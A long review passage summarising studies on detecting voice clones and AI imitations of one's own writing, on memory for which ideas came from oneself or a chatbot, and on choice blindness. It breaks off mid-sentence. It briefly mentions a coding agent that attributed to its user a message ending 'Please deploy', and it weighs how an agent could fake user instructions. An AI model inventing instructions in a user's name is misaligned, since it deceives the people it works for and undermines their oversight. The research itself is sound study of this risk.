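Studies of unfamiliar voices give a rough idea of how convincing current clones are. The table lists sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) for several of these studies, with a positive c meaning that listeners leaned towards answering "fake". The values from Lavan and colleagues are averages over individual listeners. The rest are approximate and were calculated from each study's overall percentages.

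| Study | Real clips judged real | Fakes judged real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller's 2021 study | 72.7% | 27.1% | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 64.1% | 28.8% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 64.1% | 38.7% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 67.4% | 39.2% | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | 77.5% | 28.9% | 1.3 | −0.1 |
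| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish audiobooks | 62.6% | 48.6% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 62% | 58% | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The first three rows come from an online game in which people hear a clip, judge whether it is real and then learn the answer. Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players for *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* and compared them with results from the same game in 2021. Players spotted fakes almost as well as before, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

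In signal detection terms, players seem to have become worse at telling fakes from real recordings, and a little more suspicious. Their sensitivity fell by about a quarter, while their bias moved only slightly towards "fake". If they had only become more suspicious, they would have called more of everything fake and their accuracy on fakes would have gone up, but it went down slightly.

Even this comparison is shaky. The players chose to take part, and some of the real clips came from collections that did not exist in 2021 and may have been harder to recognize as real. The game also showed players the more convincing fakes more often. For commercial systems alone, sensitivity was about 0.6, close to what Barrington and colleagues found with commercial clones in a very different experiment.

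Speaking style strongly affects how well people detect voice clones. López-Jareño's listeners were much better at telling clones from real speech in Spanish interviews than in audiobooks. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. Spontaneous speech contains hesitations and irregular rhythms that cloning software has trouble reproducing. Someone who hears a clone of themselves chatting for half a minute therefore has more clues than someone who hears a short instruction in a steady voice. An agent would be more likely to play the short instruction.

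Results also vary between speakers, which averages don't show. In the experiments by Lavan and colleagues, some clones sounded more real to listeners than recordings of the same people, and others much less real. How well someone can spot their own clone may depend partly on how well the software reproduces their voice.

If people are about as good as strangers at detecting clones of their own voice, they would mistake many clones made by current commercial systems for recordings. They are probably better, since they know their own intonation and Shimizu's participants clearly separated clones from recordings. But that experiment used one system from early 2025 and a short sample of each voice, and it collected ratings of likeness rather than yes-or-no answers.

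People may also reject real recordings of themselves. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 81% of human recordings to be human when they were mixed with fairly obvious AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when they were mixed with clones. Someone who knows that an agent can clone their voice might similarly doubt a real recording of an instruction they gave.

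## Whether people can tell an AI imitation of their own writing from the real thing

People may not be very good at judging whether a text is in their own style. The best evidence is indirect and comes from an experiment in which people edited AI drafts to sound like themselves. There seems to be no blind test in which people try to pick out AI imitations of their own writing. Researchers have instead used friends, strangers and computer programs to judge style imitations. The results depend a great deal on who or what does the judging and on how much of the person's writing the AI learned from.

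### How software compares two styles

Much of this research compares texts by their style embeddings. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is their cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|A| × |B|)

The a's are the numbers in the first embedding and the b's are those in the second. |A| is the length of the first embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and |B| is the length of the second. The highest possible similarity is 1. With only two numbers per embedding, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a single number may not correspond to any habit a reader could name, such as frequent use of semicolons.

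Developers train embedding programs on texts by known authors so that texts by the same person end up close together. But each person tends to write about the same things, so a program could learn to recognize topics instead of style. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, describes a remedy in which each training example contains two texts that one person wrote in different conversations, plus a text by someone else from the same conversation as the first. The program has to place the first text closer to the second than to the third, so matching topics doesn't help.

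Abbas tested the resulting program on 600 passages of 500 words. For each passage, the program compared the author's real continuation with one by an AI told to match the style, and chose the one with the higher cosine similarity to the original. It was right about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 100% for podcast transcripts but only 55% for academic articles, so the similarity scores are much more informative for some kinds of writing than for others.

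### Authors judging their own style

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people recruited online. Each participant chose six kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote two of the texts unaided. For the others, they listed details to include, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini model, and edited it to reflect their own style. They then rated how well each text captured that style.

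The researchers also measured style with an embedding program called LUAR. The table gives the main results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| What was compared | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measured similarity to the author's unaided writing, after editing against before | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Measured similarity to AI text, after editing against before | −0.41 | −0.44 to −0.39 |
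| Edited text's measured similarity to the author's unaided writing against its similarity to AI text | −1.43 | −1.55 to −1.32 |
| Authors' ratings of edited texts against unedited drafts | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| Authors' ratings of edited texts against their unaided texts | 0.01 | −0.17 to 0.19 |

The first two rows show that editing helped. It also moved the drafts towards each participant's own style more than towards other participants' styles, so people weren't only making the text sound more human in general. But by LUAR's measure, the edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to the participant's own writing. Participants didn't seem to notice this difference, or didn't mind it, since they rated the edited texts just as true to their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings rose with measured similarity, but the correlation was only 0.24, so similarity accounted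 for about 6% of the variation in ratings.

One explanation, which Baumler and colleagues suggest, is that people look for a few well-known signs of AI writing and overlook the rest. Some participants removed em dashes and words such as "dive", for example. Yet by LUAR's measure, a typical edited text was closer to other people's edited texts than to its own author's unaided writing, so the AI drafts must have left shared features that most people didn't remove. At least some of these traces are noticeable, because other research the team cites found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at spotting AI text.

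The other explanation is that LUAR measures features that people don't count as part of their style. Participants cared about British spelling, religious phrases in a eulogy, and "help" instead of "assistance". Some added the kind of clichés that others took out. If someone is happy to write "She will forever be a part of our lives", they aren't wrong about their own style just because a program classifies the phrase as typical of AI.

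LUAR is also a fairly rough guide to authorship. When the team gave it one unaided text to match with the same person's other text among 81 candidates, it ranked the right one first 45% of the time. Guessing would achieve 1%, but the result still means that one person's two texts often looked less alike than texts by different people. AI drafts, by contrast, closely resembled each other. Some of the large gap in the third row is probably due to normal variation in people's writing between occasions, especially since participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks from the ones they edited.

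Both explanations are probably partly true, and the experiment can't separate them. A follow-up could point out the remaining AI features to authors and ask them to rate the texts again. If their ratings fell, they had probably missed something they cared about.

None of this tests whether people can recognize an imitation. The AI had not seen the participants' writing and wasn't trying to imitate it, and participants knew which texts they had just edited. They had supplied the details and worked on the wording, which gave them reasons to feel that the result was theirs. A person can also think a text represents their style well without believing that they wrote it.

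In a blind test, researchers would mix each participant's old texts with AI imitations on similar subjects and ask the participant whether they wrote each one. The answers would show how often participants accept imitations as their own and how often they reject their own writing. The researchers would also have to make sure that participants were judging the style rather than remembering the text.

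### People who know the author

Friends have no memory of writing a text, so they have to judge it by its style and content. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person, and then said which it was. The AI systems imitated 12 people. Some systems were large commercial models with a sample of the person's chats in the prompt, and others were copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the person's message history. Most could also look up facts about the person in a store of "memories" drawn from the messages.

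The d′ values below are calculated from the percentages. They show how well participants could tell each system from a real acquaintance.

| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 71% | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memories | 5% | 2.1 |
| o1, prompted, with memories | 13% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memories | 25% | 1.2 |
| Llama, trained on 500 examples, with memories | 25% | 1.2 |
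| Llama, trained on 4,000 examples, with memories | 35% | 0.9 |
| Llama, trained on all available messages | 42% | 0.7 |
| Llama, trained on all available messages, with memories | 44% | 0.7 |

The prompted models were often recognizable because their writing was too enthusiastic. Fine-tuning made a small model considerably more convincing than the prompted models, and the memories added little to its success rate. Participants could still tell the best imitation from the real person, but not well. Their sensitivity was about the same as in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, where strangers judged whether voices were real or cloned. They also mistook real acquaintances for AI 29% of the time.

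*Panza* (2024) describes an email assistant that runs on the user's own computer. In a small test, judges found 24% of genuine emails suspicious, compared with 64% of those from a model that hadn't been trained on the user's emails. They often found emails from models with that training credible.

In the *IMPersona* experiment, people who frequently texted with the imitated person or had more experience with AI were better at detecting the AI. Closeness to the person was not a significant predictor, and even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely exchanged texts. Familiarity with someone's writing seems to help more than closeness to them. This might give authors an advantage with imitations of themselves, though they may not have noticed their own habits, even after years of writing.

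Participants exposed the AI most reliably by asking about things that had just happened, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about where the other person was at that moment. These questions had little to do with style. They work in a live conversation but don't help someone judge a message from last month.

In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), judges compared a real person and an imitator side by side. The lead author built an AI imitation of himself by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro his autobiography, a personality test, a description of his style and relevant excerpts from ten years of messages. Twenty of his friends then chatted with him and the AI at the same time, without knowing that either was an AI. Thirteen (65%) picked the real author, which can't be distinguished from guessing in a sample this small (95% interval 43% to 82%). He was also typing in two chats at once,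 which may have made him seem less like himself.

Several friends complained that the AI overdid his style. It used too many emojis, opened messages with "Yo bruh" three times, and wrote "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. They could notice this because they saw a series of messages. In a single message, one of these phrases might have looked like good evidence that he wrote it.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used single replies. Seven friends of a volunteer saw his real answer to a question mixed with answers from five AI systems, and ranked them by how likely they were to be his. Half of the questions were small talk, such as what news he had seen recently, and half asked about his opinions and preferences. The friends ranked his real answer first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of him, ranked some of the AI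 answers above his.

The friends may have recognized his opinions as much as his style. Fine-tuning mainly helped the AI match the way he chatted, and looking up old messages mainly helped it match his preferences. The systems that did both were the most convincing. They all used a small model with 7 billion parameters, so a larger one might have done better.

### Strangers

Strangers can judge style only by comparison with samples of the author's work. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon had 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing programs, compete with AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and the models received the same description of a real passage's content, 20 excerpts by the author and notes on style. Judges then saw the real passage with one human and one AI imitation, and chose the imitation closer in style. The expert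 judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the other judges were 131 people recruited online.

| Judges | Prompted AI judged closer in style | Fine-tuned AI judged closer in style |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28% | 81% |
| Lay readers | 47% | 80% |

Fine-tuning on an author's books appears to have made a very large difference. In the University of Michigan School of Information's interview *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon plausibly suggests that a fine-tuned model relies less on the clichés common in text from models that are only prompted, because it has learned the author's recurring rhythms and word choices. Fine-tuned models still struggled with some authors, such as Tony Tulathimutte, who has written fewer books and whose tone shifts sharply.

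The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the prompted imitations came from three models and covered all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. Lay readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so it is hard to say what they were responding to.

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, the AI competed with human imitators. The results show that a fine-tuned model can copy an author's style better than a trained writer can, but not that readers would mistake the copy for the author's own work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the real passages because judges might have read them before or found them online. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, which introduces a podcast about Chakrabarty's research, describes students who preferred the imitations to "the writers themselves", but the experiment did not make that comparison.

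In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, an informal test from May 2026, the essayist Richard Hanania wrote two short opinion pieces and had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT write their own versions. His prompts listed the arguments to make but contained no samples of his writing, so the models relied on what they had already learned about him. Of the roughly 600 readers who tried to pick out his version, 67% were right about the first piece and 47% about the second, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. For the second piece, 38% chose Claude's version.

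Regular readers did no better than people who didn't know his work, which seems to conflict with the results from *IMPersona* and from Guo's experiment. One reason may be that Hanania had told the models what to argue, so knowing his opinions was less useful. It could even mislead people. Claude's version mentioned Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, and 22 of the 32 readers who brought up Bukele or El Salvador in their comments chose the wrong text. The reference was exactly what they expected from him. (The readers were volunteers and there were only two essays, so these figures are a rough guide at best.)

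Hanania examined Claude's imitations of his writing, although he knew which texts were his own. He noticed that Claude had used "unhinged", a word he says he would never use, and had mocked people who couldn't name three Salvadoran cabinet ministers, when he couldn't name one. A friend might not know either of these things about him. But he also thought one of Claude's jokes was very good, and he might have taken it for his own if he had found it among his drafts a year later.

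### Why prompting looks weak and fine-tuning strong

The strictest tests of prompted imitations use software. Wang and colleagues had models imitate ordinary writers from five samples each, then ran a program that checks whether two texts have the same author. It attributed about 96% of the imitated emails to the person being imitated, but only about 19% of the imitated blog posts.

Even the result for emails is weaker evidence about style than it seems. When the models received only a summary of what to write, with no samples of the person's style to copy, the program still accepted about 85% of their emails, so it must have been responding largely to the subject matter. GPTZero, a separate detector, classed over 99% of the genuine texts as human, but never more than 55% of any model's imitations in a category, and often far fewer. An imitation could therefore be accepted as the right author's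 work without being classed as human.

These weak results are compatible with the success of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues left fine-tuning out because most people supply only a few samples and a separate model for every user would be expensive. Adding up to ten samples to the prompt hardly helped, but fine-tuning uses far more text, so the author's habits can replace some of the model's usual ones. The judging also differed, since Wang's programs compared each imitation with the author's real writing, while Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges only had to decide which of two imitations was closer.

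*IMPersona* helps connect the two sets of results because it imitated private individuals, not famous authors, and used both prompting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still worked better, even though the fine-tuned model was much smaller. With 500 training examples, however, the fine-tuned model only matched the best prompted model, so an AI agent with years of someone's chats could probably imitate them much better than one that has seen a few dozen of their messages.

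Fine-tuning can also defeat detectors. Pangram, another detection program, correctly classified all six texts in Hanania's test, where the AI versions were produced by prompting a model. But The Decoder reports that detectors missed almost all of the fine-tuned texts in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a closely related study by Chakrabarty, Dhillon and a colleague.

Most of these tests used models from 2024 or early 2025, so they may well understate how closely current models can imitate someone's writing. There is little evidence on newer models. Gupta and Ishihara found that most models available in January 2026 still struggled to imitate product reviewers from a single sample. Claude Opus 4.7 did quite well with Hanania's second essay, but it had presumably learned from a lot of his published writing.

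The same model is also good at recognizing well-known writers. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, gave it 125 words she hadn't published, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other people. But a model that can recognize a style can't necessarily reproduce it, and most of Hanania's readers could tell his first essay from Claude's version.

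### Why short instructions are hard to recognize

The texts in these experiments were mostly much longer than an instruction to an AI agent. Wang's texts averaged about 300 to 600 words, and Abbas's passages were 500. Piper's text was only 125 words, but it came from a professional writer making jokes about television. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes another columnist, Megan McArdle, who found that Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction to identify her.

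Ordinary chat seems to give people fewer clues to who is writing. Wellyanto and colleagues also ran games without any AI, in which one friend imitated another and a third had to pick out the real one. The judges were right in 17 of 30 games, about what guessing would produce. The person being imitated sent about 23 messages per game, averaging seven words each, or roughly 160 words. A single instruction might contain a twentieth as much text.

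Style consists largely of tendencies that show up only over many sentences, such as how often someone uses a certain word or leaves out a comma. A plain instruction also leaves little room for choice, so thousands of people might write "Delete the old backups" in exactly those words. The message that Dwyer's coding agent attributed to him ended with "Please deploy", which almost any programmer could have written.

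Some people have habits that appear even in short messages. Suppose someone writes "pls" instead of "please" in 80% of their requests, while other people do so in 20%. That person is then four times as likely as a stranger to write "pls" in a request, so the word helps distinguish their messages from a stranger's. But an AI that has read their messages can also write "pls" 80% of the time, and then the word doesn't help distinguish their messages from the AI's.

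The AI might overdo the habit, as the imitation of Wellyanto did, and write "pls" every time. This would look suspicious over 20 messages, because the real person would use "pls" in all 20 only about 1% of the time, but it would be almost impossible to notice in one message. Spelling mistakes, missing capitals and favourite greetings are weak clues for the same reason, and an agent that works for someone every day sees plenty of examples of all of them.

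In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, friends often recognized a reply of only a sentence or two. But half of the questions were about the volunteer's opinions and preferences, which his friends knew, and even the everyday questions left him free to decide what to say. By contrast, an instruction such as "Run the tests again before you merge" expresses no taste or opinion that would set one user apart from another. Someone who sees it in a log under their own name will probably think it sounds like them, because nearly everyone who does that kind of work writes that way.

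## How well people remember which words were theirs after working with an AI

A short instruction usually has too little style to show who wrote it, so the supposed author has to remember whether they gave it. People are fairly good at remembering whether they have seen a text before. They are worse at remembering who thought of it, particularly if they worked on it with someone else. In one experiment, people reworded some of a chatbot's ideas and a week later claimed about 62% of those ideas as their own.

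### How people work out where a memory came from

The usual explanation for such mistakes is the source monitoring framework, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson and two colleagues set out in 1993. Johnson and Mitchell explain in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* that memories don't normally carry a label giving their origin. People infer the origin from whatever else they remember, such as where they were, what they saw and what they were thinking.

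Someone who remembers deleting two earlier versions of a message will conclude that they wrote it, while someone who only remembers it appearing on the screen will conclude that they read it. These inferences are often right, because memories of imagined events tend to contain less sensory detail than memories of real ones, and more traces of deliberate thought. But the two kinds of memory overlap a lot, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

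People mostly make these judgments quickly, but they can also check them. Johnson and Mitchell describe someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town. People are more likely to check when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors if they were distracted at the time, if the possible sources are similar, or if they have to answer in a hurry. When they remember few details, they rely on how familiar the text feels and how easy it is to read, which are poor evidence of who wrote it.

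People do have an advantage with their own words. They remember things better when they have produced them than when they have only read them, which is known as the generation effect. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, found it in all five of their experiments with words. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, gave 45 people familiar word pairs such as "bacon and eggs", some with the second word missing so that participants had to supply it. Participants later scored 89.8% at recognizing the pairs they had completed and 82.8% at recognizing the others. (These scores subtract false alarms.)

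This advantage can also mislead people. Someone who expects to remember their own words may attribute a sentence to somebody else if it seems only vaguely familiar. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. It could lead a user to reject an instruction they really gave.

### Taking ideas and giving them away

In an experiment Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published in 1989, groups of four students took turns naming examples of categories. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and later to think of ones nobody had mentioned. According to a summary quoted by The Marginalian (2014), 75% of the students included at least one plagiarized example when recalling their own, and 70% did so when trying to think of new ones. This mistake is called unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia.

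Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a much lower figure for the same research, saying participants claimed other people's ideas in 3% to 9% of cases. The figures are compatible because each student gave many answers. Someone who makes this mistake in 7% of their answers has about a 69% chance of making it at least once in 16 answers. The students had to recall as many examples as they had originally given, so some of the errors may have been guesses.

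People can also plagiarize a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had.

Working on someone else's idea makes people more likely to claim it as their own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), groups of four thought of new uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Participants then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others and left the rest alone. A week later, 27 of them tried to recall their own ideas. They claimed about 2% of other people's ideas that they had left alone, 4% of those they had pictured and 11% of those they had improved. A second experiment, about improving student life, found a smaller but still clear increase.

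The effect was the same whether participants improved the ideas for their own use or for an older adult's. In earlier experiments that Perfect and Stark describe, the effect persisted when people were offered money to avoid plagiarism, and improving ideas twice produced up to 13 times as many plagiarized ideas. Picturing an idea that someone else had already improved did not have this effect. People probably confuse improving an idea with inventing it because both take the same kind of mental effort. Editing an AI's suggestion also takes this kind of effort.

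Experiments in which people recall only their own ideas can't show how often they credit those ideas to someone else. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) had people work in pairs to name examples of categories, and later list their own and their partner's answers in separate columns. After a day, the 19 participants put 6% of their own answers in their partner's column and 9% of their partner's answers in their own. After a week, the figures were 17% and 22%. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically reliable, so this experiment is not strong evidence that people mainly err in their own favour.

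### A week after working with a chatbot

The most direct evidence about AI comes from an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues with 184 people in the US and UK. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, they first listed five ideas in one to three keywords each, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini. When they worked with the chatbot, they could delete text in the answer box but not type it, so the text had to come from the chatbot.

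About six days later, participants saw 60 sentences, each with the problem it addressed. Forty came from their first session and 20 were new. They said whether they remembered working on each one. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the test would be about remembering their earlier work.

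The table gives estimates of how often participants got the source right.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues also report these results as changes in odds, which sound more dramatic. Compared with working entirely alone, participants' odds of correctly identifying where an idea came from were 95% lower when the chatbot supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when they had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence. Their odds of correctly identifying the source of the sentence were about 65% lower in both cases.

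To convert odds to percentages, start with the 92.4% accuracy for work done alone. That means 92.4 right answers for every 7.6 wrong ones, or odds of about 12.2. Reducing the odds by 95% leaves 0.61, and

0.61 / (1 + 0.61) = 0.38

Accuracy fell from 92% to 38%, which is worse than flipping a coin. For sentences, it fell from 91.5% to 79%, a much smaller drop than the 65% reduction suggests.

### Claiming the chatbot's ideas and disowning one's own

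Participants could credit only themselves or the chatbot, so each error gave credit to the wrong one. When participants had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time. When the chatbot had written a sentence about their idea, they credited the idea to the chatbot 36% of the time. In these mixed cases, they made fewer errors about who wrote the sentences, and the errors were about equally common in both directions. They claimed 20% of the chatbot's sentences as their own and credited 21% of their own sentences to the chatbot.

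Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixing human and AI work particularly impairs memory for where an idea came from. Signal detection theory suggests a somewhat different explanation. The table gives participants' approximate sensitivity (d′) and bias (c), calculated from the overall percentages. A negative c means participants leaned towards answering "mine".

| Who wrote the sentence | Own ideas claimed | Chatbot's ideas claimed | d′ | c |
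|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 92% | 62% | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Chatbot | 64% | 21% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Participants were about equally good at telling their own ideas from the AI's whether they or the AI had written the sentence. But they were much more likely to say an idea was theirs if they had written the sentence. This makes sense because the test showed them the sentence and not the original keywords, so someone who recognized their own sentence could easily infer that the idea was also theirs. That inference is correct only when the idea and the sentence came from the same source.

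On this reading, people are mediocre throughout at remembering where ideas came from, and their high accuracy for work done entirely alone comes partly from a convenient assumption. The same calculation for sentences gives a d′ of about 2.2 when the idea was the participant's and 2.0 when it was the chatbot's, so participants remembered who wrote the words considerably better than who had the idea.

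Some of the 62% may also reflect disagreement about what counts as an idea. One participant took the words "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and wrote a sentence about buildings, roads and utilities that can withstand floods and heatwaves. If they later said the underlying idea was their own, they may have been thinking of the details they added. Similarly, if an agent proposes a cleanup and the user decides which folders to include, it can be unclear whose instruction it was.

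### How much was memory and how much was guessing

A correct answer doesn't prove that someone remembered, since half of all guesses between two options would be right anyway. Zindulka and colleagues therefore fitted a model that separates recognizing a sentence, remembering its source and guessing. It has four probabilities, which they estimated separately for ideas and sentences:

| Probability | Ideas | Sentences |
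|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an item from the first session | 86% | 86% |
| Remembering the source of a recognized item | 39% | 62% |
| Guessing "with AI" if the source is forgotten | 43% | 60% |
| Accepting an item that is actually new | 29% | 29% |

According to the model, the average participant recognizes 86 out of 100 sentences from the first session and remembers who had the idea for about 34 of them. They guess who had the idea for the other 52 they recognize. About half of the ideas came from the chatbot, so roughly 26 of these guesses are right. Lucky guesses make up more than two fifths of the correct answers about ideas.

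Participants who had forgotten the source tended to guess that the idea was their own and the sentence was the chatbot's. The guesses about sentences are a little surprising, because Zindulka and colleagues had suggested that fluent AI writing might give people a compelling illusion of having written it themselves. Participants may instead have treated polished writing as a sign of AI.

The model can't show whether mixed work damages memory, because it uses the same probabilities for all four combinations of human and AI work. It also can't fully separate memory from reliable inferences based on style, and may count both as remembering. About 58% of participants mentioned using clues such as tone, grammar, length, or British and American English. Zindulka and colleagues argue that memory must have played a large part, since people trying to identify AI text are usually right only 50% to 55%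 of the time. That comparison is useful but not decisive, because people know their own spelling and habits better than a stranger's.

Participants' confidence was not much of a guide to whether they remembered the source of an idea correctly. For the chatbot ideas they had written up themselves, they were right only 38% of the time, but their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong. For work they had done entirely alone, they were about 11 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

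At the end, participants also overestimated their overall accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These are relative figures, so someone who scored 60% on ideas would typically have guessed about 67%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because participants estimated how many ideas they had assigned correctly, while their actual scores also included credit for rejecting new sentences. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka advises documenting from the outset how content is created.

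### Accepting sentences they had never seen

Participants said they remembered working on 27% of the new sentences. The rate was 18% for sentences about problems they had never worked on and 39% for sentences about problems they had. The 39% is surprising because the researchers had put a proper name in each of those sentences to make it distinctive. One was a recommendation to use "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" to collect plastic from the ocean.

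Saying "I worked on this" is different from saying "I wrote this". If people guess about new sentences the way they guess about forgotten ones, which is an assumption of the model, participants claimed to have written about one in nine of the new sentences themselves, without AI. This is the experiment's closest parallel to a user accepting an instruction they never gave. A made-up instruction would probably concern a project the user was working on, so the higher acceptance rate for familiar problems is more relevant.

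### Where this resembles work with an AI agent

People who use agents often put the AI's ideas into their own words or have the AI word their ideas. For example, an agent may suggest checking the old backups before a move, and the user may then type that request in their own words. This resembles the condition in which participants wrote up the chatbot's ideas, so the user may later remember the whole plan as theirs. Or the user may give a rough description of what they want and let the AI turn it into a detailed prompt. They might later deny that the request was their idea because they don't recognize the wording.

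Editing a suggested prompt falls in between. The experiment didn't test editing, since participants could only delete parts of the chatbot's text, but research on improving other people's ideas suggests that editing would make users more likely to claim the suggestion as their own. Clicking to approve a ready-made instruction is more like using the chatbot for both steps. Participants recognized about 88% of the sentences they produced that way, compared with about 98% of those they produced alone, so users may sometimes forget that they approved an instruction.

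Long sessions probably add to the confusion, because they contain many similar messages and users often do something else while the agent works. People may also pay little attention to whether information comes from an AI. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 people trivia statements on simplified screenshots of websites, half of them from sites with AI-written content. Participants recognized the statements well. But when they had forgotten which site a statement came from, they had only a 12% chance of remembering that it was a human site and essentially no chance of remembering that it was an AI site. They barely remembered the individual sites either, so they may have ignored the sources. The study is also weaker evidence about remembering one's own words, because participants hadn't written the statements.

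These experiments differ from work with an agent in important ways. Zindulka's participants were brainstorming for pay, and nothing depended on their answers a week later. A user may remember an instruction better if it was important to their work or if they knew they would have to account for it. Nobody tried to deceive the participants by changing their sentences or insisting that they had written something they hadn't. They also saw whole sentences, typically 26 words long, which gave them more to recognize than a short instruction like "run the tests again" would. A user may have typed that instruction dozens of times, so remembering it doesn't tell them whether they typed it on a particular day.

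## What people do when shown altered versions of their own answers

People often accept a record of their own answer, choice or statement after someone has secretly changed it, and some go on to explain why they gave an answer they never gave. Unlike Zindulka's team, the experimenters in these studies presented the false answers as the participants' own. Participants objected to almost all of the alterations in some experiments and to fewer than one in ten in others. The results apply only by analogy to instructions given to an AI agent.

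### Swapped photographs and reversed opinions

Petter Johansson and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind in 2005. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

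*'This Is the Person You Selected'* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports that participants missed 308 of the 354 swaps, or 87%. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) gives a detection rate of 26%, which presumably includes swaps that participants mentioned only afterwards. Some participants justified their choice with details from the wrong photograph, such as earrings that the woman they had chosen wasn't wearing.

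Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice. The invented reasons are an example of confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons for, or memories of, something that did not happen. Johansson's team also described such a trick to participants and asked whether they would have noticed it, and most were confident that they would have.

A slight preference for one stranger's face is easy to forget, so in 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment with moral and political opinions. They asked people in a park to rate their agreement with statements on a clipboard, for example that governments should be forbidden from large-scale surveillance of email and internet traffic. When people turned the page, a sticky patch on the back of the clipboard pulled off some of the statements and uncovered reversed versions. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance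 should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants missed more than half of the reversals. Cochran (2015) reports in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* that 69% of them accepted at least one reversal and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position. Those who argued for the opposite must have taken in the new wording. One changed word in a long statement is easy to overlook, but people who overlooked it would have gone on defending their real opinion.

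Lind and colleagues (2014) altered what people heard themselves say as they spoke. They studied whether speakers would accept a word they had not said as their own. The team interpreted the speakers' acceptance as a sign that people rely partly on hearing themselves to know what they have said. Because the study examined people as they spoke, it doesn't show how they would judge an altered recording weeks later.

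### Correcting a record without suspecting it

People can disagree with an altered record of their own answers and still believe it is genuine. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) provides the clearest evidence of this. Its 54 participants, mostly students at Lund University in Sweden, watched a four-minute film in which two men kidnap a young woman at a bus stop. They then judged 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses", by marking a 96 mm line from "Disagree" to "Agree".

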